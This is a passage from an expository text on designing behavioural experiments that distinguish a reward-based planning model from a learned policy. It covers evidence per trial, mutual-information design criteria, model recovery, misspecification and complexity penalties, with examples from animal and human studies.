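0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081 nats.

Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or 3.00 nats, which takes about 37 trials. At 0.9 and 0.1, a trial yields 1.76 nats, so about two trials are enough. These are averages, and in the first case about half of 37-trial experiments would fall short of 20 to 1. For a 90 per cent chance of reaching those odds, the experimenter would need about 100 trials in the first case and four in the second.

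Scoring only first choices gives one trial per animal for each change. Getting a hundred trials would take a hundred animals, or a hundred changes for the same animal, which would give it a lot of practice with changes. Four trials are much easier to get, so the models' predictions need to differ widely in tests of this kind.

Experimenters can often make the models' predictions differ more by increasing the difference in payoff between the options. Under the noisy choice rule, the probability of choosing the better of two options is 1/(1 + exp(−slope × gap)), where the gap is the difference in payoff and the slope is 1/β. With a slope of 0.05 per point, this probability is 62 per cent for a gap of 10 points and 99 per cent for a gap of 100. If two models each favour a different option by 10 points, a trial yields 0.12 nats of evidence on average, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about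 25 trials. If the gap is 100 points, a single trial yields 4.9 nats. The gaps of 10 and 20 points in the gem game were therefore small for telling the models apart.

People sometimes press the wrong key, and when the models make very confident predictions, one slip can count heavily against the correct model. With a gap of 100, it would shift the odds against that model by a factor of about 150. If both models assume that people choose at random on 5 per cent of trials, the factor falls to 31, and a trial still yields 3.2 nats of evidence on average.

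Changing the payoffs may also change how the subject chooses, as it did in Kool and colleagues' version of the two-step task, where people planned more because planning earned them more. Akam and colleagues point out that researchers need some randomness in the two-step task to tell the strategies apart, but that too much makes planning not worth the effort.

### Optimal experimental design

When there are many models and many settings to choose, researchers can have a computer search for the best design. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, treat each design as a gamble whose payoff depends on the result of the experiment. The researcher gives each model *m* a prior probability p(m) and works out how likely it makes each result *y* under design *d*, averaging over the model's possible settings. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability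 p(m|y, d). The value of the design is

U(d) = Σₘ p(m) Σᵧ p(y|m, d) ln[p(m|y, d)/p(m)].

This quantity, the mutual information, is how much the experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. The computer calculates it for many designs and keeps the one with the highest value.

Suppose that in the two-door example the inferred reward and the copied policy start with even odds, an uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Another trial in the original arrangement has a value of 0, because both models give the left door a probability of 0.95. The first trial after the swap has a value of 0.49 nats, so on average it removes 71 per cent of the uncertainty.

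If we add the policy trained on many layouts and give all three models equal probability, the swap still removes 41 per cent of the uncertainty, even though it can't separate this policy from the reward at all. A designer who mainly wants to compare two models should therefore also calculate the value for that pair. *Optimizing experimental designs for model selection of ion channel drug-binding mechanisms* is open to a similar problem. It compares 15 models of how drugs bind to cells and maximises the median difference between pairs of predictions. With 105 pairs, a design could score well even if 52 pairs made identical predictions.

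The best design for measuring a reward can be a poor one for testing whether a subject has a fixed reward. Villin and colleagues assumed that an expert had a reward and chose dynamics that revealed as much as possible about it. An experimenter measuring how much an animal values food relative to water would offer amounts between which it is nearly indifferent, but to test whether it replans, they would make one option so much better that a planner would almost always take it.

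*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) used a computer to design a game with three slot machines. Researchers usually give the machines moderate probabilities of paying out. The computer chose probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.6 for one block of 30 choices and 1, 1 and 0 for another. When two machines always pay, neither is better, so a tendency to repeat the last choice is easy to see. In an experiment with 326 people, these designs left less uncertainty than the usual designs did about which of three models best described each person.

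Experts don't always find such designs themselves. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* cites a 2018 study by Balietti and colleagues in which experts in economics and behavioural science proposed a design that was more expensive and less informative than the computer's.

*A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* explains that researchers typically can't construct the best design without already knowing which model is true and what its settings are. They can instead average over prior probabilities or update the design as results come in, as Cavagnaro and colleagues did in an experiment on how quickly people forget lists of words.

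One study compared three formulas for forgetting and used a computer to choose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds. The computer started with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, then chose new ones after each participant. The experiment had four runs, each with five participants. Two runs favoured the same formula, with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.996, and the other two were inconclusive. Participants differed in how much they remembered, and an efficient choice of delays couldn't remove those differences. *Knowing what to know* shows that updating the design can also worsen biases in choosing between models when the prior assumptions are wrong.

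### Testing the design on simulated subjects

Model recovery checks whether a planned experiment would identify the right model if it were among the candidates. The researcher generates artificial data from each model, fits every model to each data set, and counts how often each one fits best. The resulting table, called a confusion matrix, gives the probability that each model fits best, given the model that generated the data.

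Suppose the experimenter uses one animal in each of the three tests at the doors and picks the model that matches the most choices, breaking ties at random. If the animals replan and follow the plan 95 per cent of the time, the experimenter picks the reward model in about 90 per cent of experiments. If they follow the plan only 70 per cent of the time, that falls to 47 per cent, so the experimenter would need more animals.

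Wilson and Collins simulated five models making 1,000 choices between two slot machines. The simplest pressed buttons at random, and the most complex learned the machines' values and also tended to repeat its choices. The analysis always identified the random model from its data, but it identified the complex model only 30 per cent of the time. The models were much easier to tell apart when their choices were less noisy, so researchers should simulate subjects about as noisy as the real ones.

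A scientist with real data knows which model won and has to infer which one produced the data. In the same simulations, if the random model won, there was only a 54 per cent chance that it had produced the data, because noisy versions of the other models also look random. If the complex model won, the chance was 97 per cent, even though that model was the hardest to recover. Both figures assume that the five models were equally likely beforehand.

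Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) developed a related method called landscaping, which checks how well each of two models fits data generated by the other. If a flexible policy fits a planner's choices almost perfectly but the planner can't fit the policy's choices, a good fit by the policy is weak evidence for it.

### When the true model is missing from the list

These methods compare only the models on a list, so they can favour one even if all of them are wrong. Suppose an experimenter swaps the rooms and compares only the inferred reward and the copied policy, but the animal chooses doors at random. Each choice multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of one model or the other. If the experimenter stops once the odds pass 20 to 1, the experiment will end after four trials on average, with odds of 361 to 1 in favour of a wrong model. According to *Efficiency in sequential testing*, the properties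 of such tests change when neither model produced the data.

A longer experiment that also checked how well each model fits the data on its own would catch this error. Over 100 trials, the reward model predicts about 95 choices of the right door and the copied policy about 5, so 55 such choices would fit neither. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the winning model with its fitted settings and comparing the result with the real behaviour.

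That check fails if the missing model makes the same predictions as one on the list. An animal that works like the policy trained on many layouts will go right about 95 times, so the reward model will win the comparison and pass the check. The experimenter would discover the mistake only by trying another kind of change, such as crossing the corridors.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines a model as misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true output. An optimised design can make this problem worse, because researchers then use the same model to gather the data and to interpret them (*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2023). For example, if they assume that a relationship is a straight line, the design may put every measurement at the two ends of the range, and the data then can't reveal a curve.

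Something like this may have happened with the slot machines. A model that tends to repeat or avoid its last choice was the best fit for 45 per cent of people under the optimised design, but only 14 per cent under the usual designs. A model that switches between exploring and sticking with good options was the best fit for 18 per cent under the optimised design and 51 per cent under the usual ones. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may change their strategy to suit the machines, which none of their models could do. In that case, more data from either design would increase confidence in an incomplete model.

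They recommend using several different kinds of design, even if some score lower. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) offers a way to score designs by how well they detect that a model is wrong. In the door experiment, the experimenter could include some tests in which all the models on the list predict the same behavior. If the animal did something else, the list would be incomplete.

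### A rival trained on one more environment

If animals behave as the reward predicts in all three tests at the doors, a critic can still train a new policy, on layouts with crossed corridors, that makes the same three predictions. The critic can add a fourth test to the training if the experimenter thinks of one. A large enough policy can store the right response to any finite set of tests, so on this view, transfer tests can rule out particular policies but never policies in general.

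A defender of the reward can reply that the policy needs more and more data and parameters to match what the reward predicted from the start, and that this should count against the policy. Ten layout features with two forms each give 1,024 possible layouts. A policy that stored each layout separately would need 1,024 entries, while the reward for food would stay the same. A network that generalised between layouts would need fewer, but it would still have to learn how the features combine.

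Complexity penalties are one way to make this argument precise. The Bayesian information criterion gives each model a score of

k ln T − 2 ln L,

where *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *T* the number of choices and *L* the likelihood of those choices at the best settings. Lower scores are better. Suppose the experimenter has 100 choices from four layouts (the original and the three tests). A policy with a separate probability for each layout has four parameters, and the reward model has one, the value of food. If they fit equally well, the policy's score is 3 ln 100, or 13.8, worse, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the reward.

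The critic can fairly reply that the penalty counts only parameters the researcher fits to these 100 choices, and a policy trained beforehand on other data has none, however large it is. The reward's single number is also misleading, because its predictions depend on a planner and a description of the dynamics that the researcher supplied.

A full Bayesian comparison penalises flexibility without counting parameters. It averages a model's predictions over all the settings that were possible before the data came in, so a model that could have fitted either result gets less credit for the one that occurred. Valentin and colleagues call this the Bayesian Ockham's razor. Before the corridors cross, the reward gives the right-hand door a probability of 0.95. If the critic is willing to train the policy to choose either door, the policy in effect gives that door a probability of 0.5, and an animal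 that goes right shifts the odds towards the reward by a factor of 1.9. If ten new kinds of change all produced the result the reward predicted, the odds would be about 600 to 1 in favour of the reward. Ten repetitions of the same change would add much less, because the policy would learn the answer from the first few.

To register predictions in advance, both sides freeze their models and publish their predictions for a new kind of change before anyone collects the data. The critic can still train another policy afterwards, but fitting a known result doesn't count as predicting it. Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case of a model with one parameter for every choice, which fits past choices perfectly but makes no predictions in a different setting. A policy that had learned something general would predict the new choices well, and its size would not be a reason to reject those predictions.

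Even if a frozen policy kept matching the reward's predictions, researchers who know what the subject has experienced could compare that experience with the training the policy needed. A policy that needs training on 1,000 layouts poorly explains the behavior of a laboratory rat that has seen ten, unless evolution has supplied what the other layouts would have taught it. This argument is much weaker for adult humans, because nobody has recorded their experience.
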